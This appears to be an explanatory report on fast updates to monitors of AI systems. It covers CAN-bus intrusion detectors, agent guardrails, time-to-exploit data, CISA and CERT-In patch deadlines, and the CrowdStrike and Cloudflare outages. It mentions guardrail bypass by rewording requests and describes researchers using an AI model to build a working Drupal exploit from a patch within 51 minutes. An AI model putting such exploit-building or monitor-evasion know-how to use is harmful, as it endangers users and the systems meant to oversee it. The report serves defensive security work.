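# Fast security updates and safety verification in the monitoring of AI systems

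## What is a monitor of an AI system, and what does it mean to update one?

A monitor of an AI system is software that watches the system for attack, misuse or dangerous behaviour, and raises an alarm or intervenes when it finds any. Engineers update monitors often because attackers keep changing their methods. A faulty update may cause the monitor to delay, block or crash the system. Checking an update for such faults takes time, and until the check is finished, the old monitor stays in place and the attack that prompted the update still works.

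A car with automated driving functions is a small-scale example of the difficulty. Its brakes, steering, engine and sensors have their own small computers, called electronic control units, which exchange messages over a shared pair of wires called the Controller Area Network (CAN). Bosch released the CAN standard in 1986, when cars had no link to the outside world, and a CAN message carries no proof of who sent it. An attacker who gets into one unit can therefore send false messages in another unit's name. One defence is an intrusion detector, a program that checks the wires for messages a properly working car would not send.

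Suppose the manufacturer learns of an attack that floods the network with messages made up entirely of zeros. An engineer could write a rule in minutes to destroy every message whose data bytes are all zero. Kidmose and Meng (2023), in *can-logic*, compared recorded traffic from normal driving with traffic from attacks, and they list all-zero data as one sign of a crude flooding attack. But they also note that the data look the same when a car waits at a red light, because all four wheel speeds are zero. The rule would destroy those messages, along with any braking message that happened to consist of zeros.

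The damage could go beyond one lost message. *SoK* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 150 papers on CAN security, explains that a detector destroys a message by corrupting its signal while it is still on the wires, so that every receiver discards it. Each failed transmission adds 8 to an error counter in the sending unit, and once the counter passes 255 the unit drops off the network. Units normally resend a failed message automatically, so the defender's own rule might cause thirty-two failures in a row and silence a healthy brake unit almost at once. *can-train-and-test* (2023), a collection of recorded CAN traffic, lists the same effect, the suppression of brake messages, as an attack that endangers the occupants and anyone nearby.

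### Observing and blocking

The controlled system is the AI system that the monitor watches and may interrupt, together with any machinery the AI system runs. In this example, it consists of the driving functions and the brakes and steering they operate. How badly an update to the monitor can harm the controlled system depends a good deal on what the monitor can do.

Some monitors only observe. AUTOSAR, the car industry's software standards partnership, defines an intrusion detection system in its *Specification of Intrusion Detection System Manager for Adaptive Platform* as a control that detects and processes security events. The definition does not include stopping them. *Advanced IDPS Architecture for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Kalli Valappil, Vogel and colleagues, 2024) points out that AUTOSAR's module buffers and filters the events that other programs report, but cannot establish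 for certain that an intruder is present without further analysis, in the vehicle or by staff at a remote security centre.

Other monitors act on what they detect. *REACT* (Hamad, Finkenzeller and colleagues, 2024) lists 33 possible responses to an attack on a vehicle, from doing nothing or notifying an analyst to dropping messages, killing a process and isolating a unit. The stronger responses can do more harm than the attack. Serag and colleagues give the example of a compromised brake unit that sends malicious messages to the entertainment system, and say it would make no sense to cut off the brakes to stop them.

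A bad rule in an observing monitor wastes people's attention. In a blocking monitor the same rule removes messages that the controlled system needs.

### Vehicles and online services

Monitors of AI systems work in two different settings, one of which is machinery. *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes how automated vehicles use machine learning for perception (recognising lanes, signs and pedestrians) and planning (choosing a path and the braking and turning needed to follow it). Some monitors check the vehicle's behaviour directly. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) mentions monitors that compare the vehicle's motion, the condition of its actuators and its estimate of its own state, and flag any disagreement.

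CAN detectors are general security monitors that protect ordinary cars as well as automated ones. They matter for AI because driving software can only brake or steer through the car's internal network. CAN also runs in industrial automation, aircraft and medical devices, so those fields have cases similar to the braking example.

The other setting is online services, where a provider runs a language model on its own servers and customers send it requests. Increasingly, the model works as an agent, meaning it calls other programs to carry out tasks. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives the examples of sending email, moving money and editing files. Engineers usually call the monitors in this setting guardrails.

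Many guardrails are classifiers that read text. Llama Guard, for instance, is a small language model trained to sort requests and replies into categories of hazard. *AgentTrust* (2026) objects that Llama Guard's verdict on a command to delete every file on a machine will depend on the surrounding text, when what matters is that the deletion is irreversible. Newer guardrails therefore examine the action itself. The guardrail in *DreamGuard* (2026) receives each action before the agent carries it out, and returns pass, hold or block. According to *guardscope* (2026), Microsoft's Foundry service applies checks both when an agent calls a tool and when the tool returns a result. *guardscope* also lists products that only record what agents do, so monitors of agents also include some that only observe and others that can block.

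*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) gives a small worked example of a monitor for an agent that responds to computer security incidents. The monitor lets the agent collect diagnostics but blocks a destructive repair if human approval is missing or out of date. The example consists of four single runs, so it illustrates how such a block works but not how often one would be needed.

Time is short in both settings. A brake message that arrives late may be as bad as one that never arrives. In a service, a guardrail that consults a language model adds that model's delay to every decision. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) gives this delay as the reason such guardrails check conversation turns but not most tool calls. The two settings differ most in how updates are delivered. A provider can replace a monitor on its own servers, while a car maker has to get the new version into every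 vehicle. The harm from a mistake also differs, though less than one might expect, since an agent that moves money or deletes files can also do irreversible things.

### How a monitor goes wrong

A monitor can miss an attack, or it can flag or block harmless activity, which is called a false positive. In a car, a false positive triggers a warning to the driver, and perhaps an intervention, when nothing is wrong. If the monitor misses an attack, the driver gets no warning.

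Even a detector with a low false positive rate can raise too many false alarms to be useful. Kidmose and Meng consider one that wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000. A car's network carries about a million messages every five to ten minutes, so the detector would raise about 100 false alarms in that time, or one every three to six seconds. The best rate they cite for a learned detector would still produce 40. Drivers would switch the detector off or stop noticing its alarms. Kidmose and Meng conclude that designers should accept more missed attacks in return for fewer false alarms, because a car with no detector misses every attack anyway. That reasoning is sound for a first installation but weaker for an update to a detector already in service, because a more lenient rule may let through attacks that the old version caught.

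The monitor may also stop working altogether because of a crash or a timeout. The controlled system then either keeps running unguarded (the monitor fails open) or stops (the monitor fails closed). A CAN detector connected alongside the other units will normally fail open, because messages still reach those units without it. A gateway that must approve each of an agent's actions can fail closed, in which case customers lose the service until someone repairs the gateway. Which is better depends on whether stopping is safe. *Safety and Security Concept for Software Updates on Mixed-criticality Systems* (Mugarza, Yarza and colleagues) assumes in its automotive study that the system can always reach a safe state when monitoring data are missing. That assumption may not hold for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

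### Four kinds of update

An update to a monitor may be just a new rule or a new signature, which is a pattern that identifies a known attack. It is meant to affect only the messages or actions that match it. Engineers can run recorded traffic through the rule beforehand to see what it would have blocked, but this tests the rule only on the situations in the recording. The update may also crash the monitor if the monitor's program cannot handle the file that contains the new rule. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world in this way.

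Changing a threshold is a smaller update still, often to a single number. One of Kidmose and Meng's rules treats two messages as suspicious if the gap between them is less than half the shortest gap in normal traffic. An engineer who raised the half to three-quarters would catch slower floods of messages, but the threshold would also be closer to the gaps seen in normal driving. Because the new threshold applies to every message the monitor measures, it can shift the overall balance between false positives and missed attacks, even though the update adds no new pattern.

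Many detectors have learned from examples what an attack looks like, and engineers update these by retraining the model. Retraining can alter any of the values inside it, and with them its decisions on traffic that has nothing to do with the new attack. A larger model may also take longer to answer. Agirre, in *Safe and secure software updates on high-performance embedded systems*, writes of AI software generally that nobody can exhaustively evaluate in advance what a modification will do to complex decision-making. Ordinary test scores are a poor guide. Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, trained five detectors on traffic from a real vehicle and all five did well on clean data. Then they altered the data bytes of each message slightly, by at most 1 or 5 on a scale from 0 to 255. The detectors held up fairly well against induced false alarms,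 but all of them missed many more attacks. (The test assumes an attacker with full knowledge of one detector, which is generous to the attacker.)

Attackers can also exploit retraining. Some CAN detectors recognise each unit by its voltage, which drifts with conditions, so the detectors have to keep learning from new measurements. Serag and colleagues warn that an attacker can manipulate those measurements and slowly corrupt what a detector learns.

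Detection updates are new rules, changed thresholds and retrained models, all of which leave the monitor's program code unchanged. A code patch changes the program of either the monitor or the controlled system. It can disturb anything that shares a processor or memory with the patched program, including the timing of unmodified tasks. Kalli Valappil and colleagues note that AUTOSAR's standard design does not isolate the monitoring module from other applications on the same control unit. They worry that a compromised application could corrupt the monitor. Without isolation, a fault in a newly patched monitor could presumably also spread to those applications, even if the monitor only observes.

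### Why speed and checking conflict

Safety engineers and security engineers worry about different harms from the same update. Safety concerns unintended harm from malfunctions. In 2020 an automated vehicle in Taiwan drove into an overturned lorry, and preliminary studies cited by JRC suggest that its cameras may have mistaken the lorry's white roof for an overexposed part of the picture. Security concerns deliberate harm. JRC's researchers put a sticker on a stop sign, and a recognition system classified the sign as the end of a speed limit.

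Mugarza and colleagues observe that confidence in a product's safety grows over time, while trust in its security falls. Each hour the product runs without trouble is evidence that its design has no serious fault, but people keep finding new security weaknesses. Security standards therefore require regular updates, while safety practice discourages changes that are not strictly necessary.

A finished update may need two kinds of checks before it is used. Verification means showing by test, analysis or proof that the system still meets its stated requirements. For the all-zero rule, engineers might confirm that no recorded braking message matches it and that the detector still keeps up with the traffic. Certification is a formal decision by an authority or independent assessor. Agirre describes it as the judgement that a system is suitable and safe enough for its intended use. Even after a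 rule passes every test, it may have to wait for certification, sometimes for much longer than the tests took.

All this waiting lengthens the exposure window, the time from when an attack becomes possible to when the defence against it is in place. Cutting the wait short raises the chance that a fault in the update goes undetected. A simple model makes the trade explicit. Let *T* be the days spent on checking and *D* the rest of the exposure window, which covers discovering the attack and writing and delivering the update. Let *a* be the expected harm per day from the attack, *p*(*T*) the chance that a fault remains after *T* days of checking, and *H* the harm such a fault would do. The expected harm is then

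*a* × (*D* + *T*) + *p*(*T*) × *H*

The first part grows with every day of checking, and the second should shrink. Another day of checking is justified only if it reduces *p*(*T*) × *H* by more than *a*. For a monitor that only raises alarms, *H* is usually small and the update should go out quickly. For one that can silence a brake unit, *H* is enormous, and long checking may be right even during an attack. If no amount of testing covers everything a retrained model might do, *p*(*T*) levels off above zero, and further days of testing reduce it very little.

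In practice nobody knows these quantities well, and *a* depends on what the operator does in the meantime. Hamad and colleagues describe a vehicle that, while waiting for a security update, can either keep driving with a compromised part or suspend the part and lose its function.

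## How fast do attackers force monitors to change?

For ordinary software, the exposure window often starts on the day somebody publishes a flaw, because attackers read the same announcements as defenders. Security researchers use "time to exploit" to mean the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack. No public figures on time to exploit appear to exist for monitors of AI systems, so the evidence has to come from general software, mainly websites, servers and business applications.

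Most of the data comes from two public lists. The CVE list gives each known flaw an identifying number. The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started in 2021, contains the much smaller set of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

### From disclosure to attack

The most widely quoted figure comes from the Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that the site's mean time to exploit fell from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026. Over the full series, it fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.6 days by March 2026, halving about every eleven months. The series is based on about 3,500 pairs, each matching a CVE entry with an exploit, meaning a working method of attack. Later in the year, the security vendor StackHawk (2026) found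 that the mean was below zero, so the average exploit came before disclosure. The median fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero by 2023, and it can't go lower because the project counts every negative time as zero before taking the median.

Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, doubts much of this. He has a stake because he works on VulnDB, a commercial database of flaws, but his objections are specific. The site sometimes defines the end of the interval as confirmed exploitation and sometimes as the moment an exploit becomes available, which can be months before anyone attacks with it. The start of the interval is also uncertain, because CVE records do not give the date on which a flaw first became public. If the recorded date is late, an exploit that came after disclosure can appear to have come before it. For 2024, the site shows 320 flaws exploited before disclosure, while VulnDB has 89.

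StackHawk defends the mean by pointing out that the project discards the extremes at both ends before calculating it, so a few extreme cases cannot lower it much. But this trimming does not help if many of the dates are wrong in the same direction.

Data from the early years are also sparse because, as Jericho points out, hardly anyone recorded exploitation systematically in 2018. Older flaws have also had more time to be exploited late. In August 2026, according to Compliance Hub Wiki (2026), CISA set a deadline for fixing an exploited flaw numbered in the 2015 series. If the KEV listing were the first record of an attack on it, the delay would be about eleven years. No flaw from 2025 can yet have a delay of two years, so recent averages would look shorter than old ones even if attackers had not sped up. The delay is probably shrinking, since other data show the same trend, but the rate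 is doubtful, and so is the project's forecast of a one-minute average in 2028.

Rapid7 (2026), another security company, has narrower and more usable figures. Among newly disclosed flaws rated 7 or higher on the ten-point CVSS severity scale, it confirmed that attackers had exploited 71 in 2024 and 146 in 2025. CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026) reports from the same research that the median time from publication to a KEV listing fell from 8.5 days to 5.0, and the mean time to exploit from 61.0 days to 28.5. The mean is much higher because attackers take months to exploit some flaws. CISA lists a flaw only once it has evidence of attacks, so the attacks will have started somewhat earlier than day five.

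Some attackers are slower. StackHawk cites Google's threat intelligence team, which found that attackers exploited 12% of already-disclosed flaws within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. These percentages presumably leave out the many flaws that nobody ever exploited, so attackers took more than a month to exploit the other 44%.

The shortest reported time from patch to working exploit is 51 minutes, and it comes from a single experiment. The Drop Times' *Miggo Reports 51-Minute AI Exploit Test for Drupal CVE-2026-9082* describes how two researchers at the company Miggo Security waited for a patch to Drupal, a program that runs websites, on 20 May 2026. They detected the patch at 5:12 UTC and gave it to Anthropic's language model Claude, and by 6:03 they had an exploit that worked against their own test site. The model cost them less than $10, but a person had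 to step in when it got stuck. Real attackers seem to have taken longer. Security Affairs' *CVE-2026-9082* quotes Drupal's advisory, which confirmed exploit attempts on 22 May, two days after the patch, though earlier attempts may have gone unnoticed. The security firm Imperva later counted more than 15,000 attempts against almost 6,000 sites.

The two times for this one flaw are 51 minutes and two days. The first is roughly how fast a prepared expert with an AI model can work. A defender planning a schedule should probably start from two days and expect that to shrink.

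Attackers may also be able to develop an exploit before the patch is released. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, relays an open-source developer's report that his AI agents found an exploit before any public fix existed, when he had told them only roughly what the flaw was about. This is an anecdote about one flaw, but if it is typical, keeping the details secret until patch day protects users less than it used to.

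### More flaws to fix

AI also changes how many flaws people find. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reported that on 1 May 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave". Computer Weekly quotes him at more length. He argued that software of every kind has built up years of neglected weaknesses, which skilled people with AI tools can now exploit "at scale and at pace", and he expects a "forced correction". Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* adds that software vendors were already searching their own products for flaws with models not yet available to the public, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

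Whitehouse's warning is a forecast and gives no figure for the time to exploit. Early signs suggest he is right about volume. In *Security Stagflation*, the Center for Internet Security cites Verizon's finding that the median organisation faced roughly 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier. It also blames the backlog of reports for the closure of two programmes through which outside researchers reported flaws, one of them run by the developers of cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool.

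The wave of fixes and the shrinking time to exploit make each other worse. Miggo's researchers began with Drupal's patch, which showed them what had changed. Each published fix may therefore help attackers against everyone who has not yet installed it, and vendors are about to publish many more.

According to SQ Magazine's summary, the NCSC advises updating by default, turning on automatic updates even in embedded devices, and using hotpatching, which changes code in a running system without a restart. This is sound advice for an office laptop. But a car's electronic control unit is also an embedded device, and safety engineers try to prevent it from automatically installing updates that nobody has verified.

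### The deadlines governments set

On 10 June 2026 CISA issued a binding order to US federal civilian agencies, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026). The deadline for each flaw depends on four questions:

- Can the public reach the vulnerable machine, for instance over the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does a successful attack give total control of the machine, or only partial control?

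CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every CVE entry, and each agency answers the first for itself. Each question has two possible answers, so the four make sixteen combinations. Tenable, which sells scanning software, says the strictest tier covers any KEV flaw that gives total control, whether or not the machine is exposed. The agency then has three days to deal with the flaw and must also check whether an attacker has already got in. Action1's *CISA BOD 26-04* lists deadlines of 3, 14 or 60 days for other combinations. The least urgent flaws can wait until the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, according to CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

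Agencies got 180 days to comply, so Cybersecurity Dive gave 7 December 2026 as the date the scheme takes effect. CISA was already using the new tiers in August, when it gave agencies three days to fix a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server and two weeks to fix the 2015 flaw, which attackers can use only if they are already on the machine.

India's national response team published shorter limits two weeks before CISA did, in CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026):

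| Flaw | Time to patch or mitigate |
|---|---|
| Known exploited, in internet-facing and "crown-jewel" systems | 12 hours, where feasible |
| Critical and externally exposed | 1 day |
| Known exploited, in internal systems | 1 day, unless other documented controls are in place |
| Critical, in high-value internal systems | 3 days |
| High severity | 5 days, depending on risk |

Unlike CISA's limits, which are orders, these are guidance. CERT-In calls them indicative and encourages organisations to apply the blueprint according to their own risks.

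One objection to a deadline of hours or days is that it rewards whoever skips the tests. In the model given earlier, the deadline limits *T*, the days spent on checking, regardless of *H*, the harm a faulty update could do. None of CISA's four questions covers what happens if the fix itself is faulty.

Few flaws are urgent. At one large agency that CISA analysed, only 1% fell into the three-day window and 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, argued that deferring less urgent flaws frees time for the urgent ones. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to come up often and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. His concern is feasibility, but staff who cannot meet a deadline properly are the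 most likely to skip steps.

The other part of the reply, that an organisation can meet the deadline without installing the patch, is stronger. CERT-In's limits allow organisations to "patch or mitigate", and Action1 reads the American three-day limit the same way. Temporary protections can reduce the daily harm *a* while the checking continues. CERT-In suggests isolating the system, restricting access, filtering its traffic or switching off the vulnerable feature. This works well for a payroll server, but the reply is weaker for machinery, because isolating a brake controller means losing the brakes' electronic functions.

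CERT-In asks organisations to validate each fix by rescanning, penetration testing and checking the configuration. These checks are meant to confirm that the vulnerability is closed. The blueprint's patching section sets no test for whether the system still does its job on time.

Three days can also be too long. Drupal's maintainers confirmed attack attempts on the second day, so an agency that took the full three days would have been late even if the period had started when the patch was released. CERT-In's one-day limit for exposed critical flaws would have been just short enough.

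### How fast organisations patch

Organisations take much longer to fix flaws than these limits allow. The main source is Verizon's annual breach report, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives its figures for 13,000 organisations. They had fully fixed only 26% of the KEV flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, which is more than fourteen times CISA's strictest limit. (CIS calls the 43 days a mean, but CISA and Verizon's analysts, as quoted by Help Net Security, call it a median.)

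The 43-day median measures the time until the last affected machine was patched, so most machines may have had the patch much sooner. But if only about a quarter of the flaws were ever fully fixed, the median presumably covers only that quarter, and the typical flaw stayed open on at least one machine for longer.

Exploited flaws have become the most common way into an organisation, accounting for 31% of the breaches in Verizon's data. The data, which run from November 2024 to October 2025 according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), predate the recent surge in AI-assisted attacks. Verizon's researchers blame slow patching more than AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, though they expect new AI models to make things worse.

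### Which figures apply to monitors of AI systems

A flaw in the code of the gateway that approves an agent's actions can get a CVE number, and attackers can work from the patch as Miggo did. Rapid7's five-day median and the two days in the Drupal case are reasonable planning figures for code patches to monitors on internet-facing servers. If a federal civilian agency runs the monitor, CISA's deadlines also apply.

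The same figures are also relevant to detection updates. When a flaw in the controlled system becomes public, the monitor may need a rule that recognises the attack, and the rule is useful only if it is in place before the attacks start. The filtering and extra monitoring that CERT-In recommends when no patch exists are partly this kind of update. Because the rule has to protect the system until a patch is ready, its deadline can be even shorter than the patch's. But counts of new flaws overstate how often a monitor has to change, because not every flaw needs a new rule. Jericho recalls that the makers of intrusion detectors stopped writing one signature per CVE entry fairly early and turned to generic signatures, which catch many variations of an attack and sometimes unknown ones.

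These figures barely apply to monitors that classify text. An attacker who words a request to get past a guardrail usually hasn't used anything with a CVE number, and there may be no disclosure date or patch to measure from. CISA's scheme depends on CVE numbers, so a bypass without one gets no deadline. CERT-In tells organisations to watch for attempts to manipulate their AI systems through planted instructions, but it sets no time limit for updating the detectors.

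The 43-day median is the figure least likely to carry over, because it describes organisations installing other companies' patches across many machines. Providers that host their own guardrails should be much faster, while car makers could easily be slower because many vehicles are parked or out of contact. The time to exploit is equally uncertain for cars, because attackers cannot scan the internet for CAN detectors as they do for Drupal sites. Some attacks on vehicles will therefore take longer to arrive, but none of these datasets shows how much longer.

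## How has an update to a monitor broken the system it protects?

To meet a deadline of hours, a vendor needs a way to change every customer's monitor almost at once. The security company CrowdStrike built one, and so did Cloudflare, whose servers pass traffic between websites and their visitors. Both have published detailed accounts of updates that spread this way and took down their customers' systems. Their products monitor the security of office computers and websites rather than AI systems, although one of the failures began with a data file for a machine-learning classifier.

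### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's monitor, Falcon, runs a program called the sensor on customers' computers. The sensor looks for attacks and can block them. On Windows, part of it is a driver in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The driver starts before most other software and can monitor nearly everything that happens on the machine, but a serious fault in it crashes Windows. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that kernel code cannot fail and restart as an ordinary application can.

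CrowdStrike updates the sensor in two ways. A new version of the program, which includes the machine-learning models, goes through a long series of tests, then to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers can stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends small files of detection rules. Before the failure, a customer who stayed two versions behind on the program still got the newest rules. CrowdStrike promised customers more control over these files afterward, in its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

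Each rule fills in a template, a fixed list of fields built into the sensor's program, with a pattern for each field. A component called the Content Interpreter compares these patterns with activity on the machine. In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor added a template for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, a Windows mechanism for passing data between programs. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to this template, whose definition listed 21 fields although the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

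The miscount did no harm while every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field, because a wildcard matches anything and the interpreter did not have to fetch a value. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two new rules, one of which had a specific pattern in that field. The next time Windows notified the sensor of named-pipe activity, the interpreter tried to read a value that did not exist.

The 20 values are stored in memory, and the interpreter finds them through a list of 20 addresses. To get the 21st value, the interpreter went one place past the end of the list and treated whatever it found there as an address. This address passed the code's check that it was not zero, but it did not point to valid memory, so trying to read from it crashed Windows. Comparing the requested position with the length of the list would have prevented this error, called an out-of-bounds read, and CrowdStrike added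 that check six days later.

Microsoft examined crash reports from its customers and agreed with CrowdStrike that the driver had made an out-of-bounds read. Microsoft did not investigate how the contents of the rule file led to it, so the explanation involving 20 and 21 fields comes from CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike has since hired two outside firms to review its code.

CrowdStrike sent out the rules at 04:09 UTC and withdrew them 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), published the next day, estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Working with the Security Industry to Prevent Another CrowdStrike Outage* gives a smaller, direct count of more than 4 million crashes on more than 2 million machines, but this covers only customers who share crash reports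 with Microsoft. According to ABC News' *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through*, the failure grounded flights, took television channels off the air and disrupted banks, hospitals and shops.

Withdrawing the rules protected machines that had not yet received them, but it did much less for machines that had already crashed. The bad file was on their disks and the driver loads early in startup, so a machine could crash again before it fetched the correction. Thurrott's figures of about two crashes per machine fit this. Microsoft published instructions for repairing machines by hand and assigned hundreds of engineers to help. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, compared with the week before the failure. Those percentages include sensors that never crashed, so the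 share of affected machines back online was lower.

### Why the tests missed the fault

CrowdStrike had tested the template several times, always with a wildcard in the 21st field. The automated tests were twelve fixed cases, with data that engineers had chosen by hand. In March the company ran a stress test to see how the template affected the rest of the machine. The rule for that test matched any possible value, so it did not expose the missing value.

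A program called the Content Validator checks new rules before release. It compared the July rules with the template's definition, which listed 21 fields, and passed them. This check could not reveal that the definition itself was wrong and disagreed with the code. To find the mistake, someone would have had to load the new rule into a real sensor and trigger a named-pipe event. CrowdStrike did not require such a test for every new rule at the time, but has since added one.

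CrowdStrike also relied on experience. Its *Executive Summary* (2024) records four earlier releases of rules for this template, in March and April, all of which worked as expected. The preliminary review gives those successes as one reason for trusting the July rules. Mugarza and colleagues observe that confidence in a product's safety grows with trouble-free use, but such use is evidence only about situations that have occurred. None of the four releases required the 21st value, so they provided no evidence of what would happen when a rule did.

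### Certified code, uncertified rules

The driver had passed certification by Microsoft's Windows Hardware Quality Labs programme, to which CrowdStrike submits each new version of its Windows sensor. Microsoft says the tests include fuzzing (feeding a program large amounts of malformed or random input), automated source code analysis, and checks on the driver while it runs. During certification the sensor uses the rule files current at the time. Version 7.11 became generally available on 28 February and the first rule for the new template came out on 5 March, so certification had presumably finished before any rule for that template was released.

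CrowdStrike stresses that its rule files are configuration data, not code. This is accurate, and it is why a new rule needed no new certification. But the sensor's behaviour depends on both the program and the rules. The July file left the driver's code unchanged but made the driver fetch a value from position 21, which no earlier file had done. Customers were running the driver with different files from those Microsoft had certified it with. A certificate for a monitor's code is therefore little evidence that the next detection update is safe, unless somebody has shown that the code can safely handle any file it may receive.

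Requiring certification for every rule file would close this gap, but it would sacrifice most of the speed that the files exist to provide. After the failure, CrowdStrike withdrew the bad rules in 78 minutes, but it did not plan to make the code patch for the driver generally available until 9 August, three weeks after the crash. In the meantime, it changed the validator to accept only wildcards in field 21, so sensors that still had the flaw would not receive another file that triggered it.

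CrowdStrike also began releasing rules in stages and let customers decide when to receive them. Customers can pause the rules altogether, but CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* notes that a paused sensor becomes less effective over time. Microsoft prefers to fix the problem by moving as much of a security product as possible out of the kernel, including the part that reads new files.

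### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's failure of 18 November is closer to the monitoring of AI services, because the monitor was a learned classifier that examined every request on its way to a website. Cloudflare's Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score each request by how likely it is to come from a program rather than a person. Website owners can block requests with suspicious scores. The model reads a file listing its features, which are the traits of a request that it uses to calculate the score. Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bot.

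According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers changed the permissions on a database system at 11:05 UTC. Nobody had edited the model or its list of features that day. The program that builds the feature file queries this system for the names of the columns in a certain table, but the query did not specify which of two databases to search. The program had previously been able to see only one of them, but after the change it could see both, and the list came back with many duplicate entries.

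The software that read the file reserved memory for features in advance, and it had a limit of 200 features to keep it from using too much memory. The model normally used about 60. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, so the duplication must have gone further.) When the list exceeded 200, the loading step returned an error. The program had no code to handle the error at that point, so it crashed.

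Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic-handling software to a new one, and the same file affected the two versions differently. Visitors to sites on the new version got error pages. The old version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which website owners' rules treated as a sign of a bot, so sites that blocked bots would have turned away large numbers of real people.

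The fault was hard to diagnose. Cloudflare was introducing the new permissions gradually, so at first each five-minute run produced either a good file or a bad one, depending on which part of the database handled the query. The network recovered and failed several times, which made the engineers suspect an attack. Their status page, hosted elsewhere, also went down by coincidence. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but the team did not stop generating new files until 14:24. The gradual rollout of the database change gave little protection because each resulting file still went to the whole network at once.

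Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors, and the last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), published a month later, puts the outage at about two hours and ten minutes without explaining the difference. An outside measurement in ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) puts the start at about 11:30, which agrees with the first account.

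Customers who wanted to change their settings during the outage often could not log in, because the login page depended on another Cloudflare product that had also failed. Some may have bypassed Cloudflare. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies to ask afterwards, including who had approved emergency routing changes and whether temporary workarounds had become permanent. A monitor that blocks everything when it fails gives people a reason to bypass it, and they may leave the bypass in place after the monitor recovers.

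### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare was protecting its customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Its web application firewall, which checks requests for known attacks, held up to 128 kilobytes of each request in memory for inspection. The engineers began raising this limit gradually to one megabyte, the default maximum in a popular React-based framework.

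During the rollout, Cloudflare's engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules did not support the larger size. Nobody needed the tool then and it did not affect customers, so they switched it off. They made this change through a global configuration system, which cannot roll changes out gradually and sends them to every server within seconds (Cloudflare, 2025).

The tool used a rule whose action was to run a set of test rules. Cloudflare had often used the switch to disable misbehaving rules, but never one with this kind of action. The software correctly skipped the test rules but then tried to read their results, which didn't exist. This caused an error on every request that reached that point in the code. The bug had been in the old version of the software for years but was not in the new version.

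The change went out at 08:47 UTC. Automated alerts followed by 08:50, and engineers had reversed the change everywhere by 09:12. For those 25 minutes, sites that used both the old software and Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules failed. These sites accounted for about 28% of the traffic Cloudflare handles. The engineers had followed the written procedure for using the switch.

Cloudflare had decided after the November outage to release configuration changes in stages, but it had not finished the work. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, thinks that doing this for every configuration file could take months, and adds that it also slows each later release. Cloudflare (2026) announced in May that the work was complete.

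### An earlier warning, in 2019

Cloudflare had a similar failure six years earlier. On 2 July 2019 it released a firewall rule in "simulate" mode, which runs a rule on real traffic and records what it would have blocked without blocking anything. Within minutes, the rule used up the processing power of Cloudflare's web servers around the world (Graham-Cumming, 2019, *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*). The outage lasted 27 minutes, and Cloudflare reported that traffic fell by as much as 82%.

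The rule contained a regular expression, a compact way of describing a pattern in text. The critical part meant, roughly, "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". A program that searches for this pattern has to try different ways of dividing the text between the two "anythings", and each time a division fails it goes back and tries another. Graham-Cumming counted the steps for a short text consisting of an x, an equals sign and then *n* more x's:

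| *n* | Steps to find a match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23 |
| 2 | 33 |
| 3 | 45 |
| 20 | 555 |

All four counts fit the formula *n*² + 7*n* + 15. If the formula also holds for longer texts, a text with 1,000 x's after the equals sign takes about a million steps. The number of steps grows with the square of the length, so a rule that is fast on short test inputs can be extremely slow on a long request.

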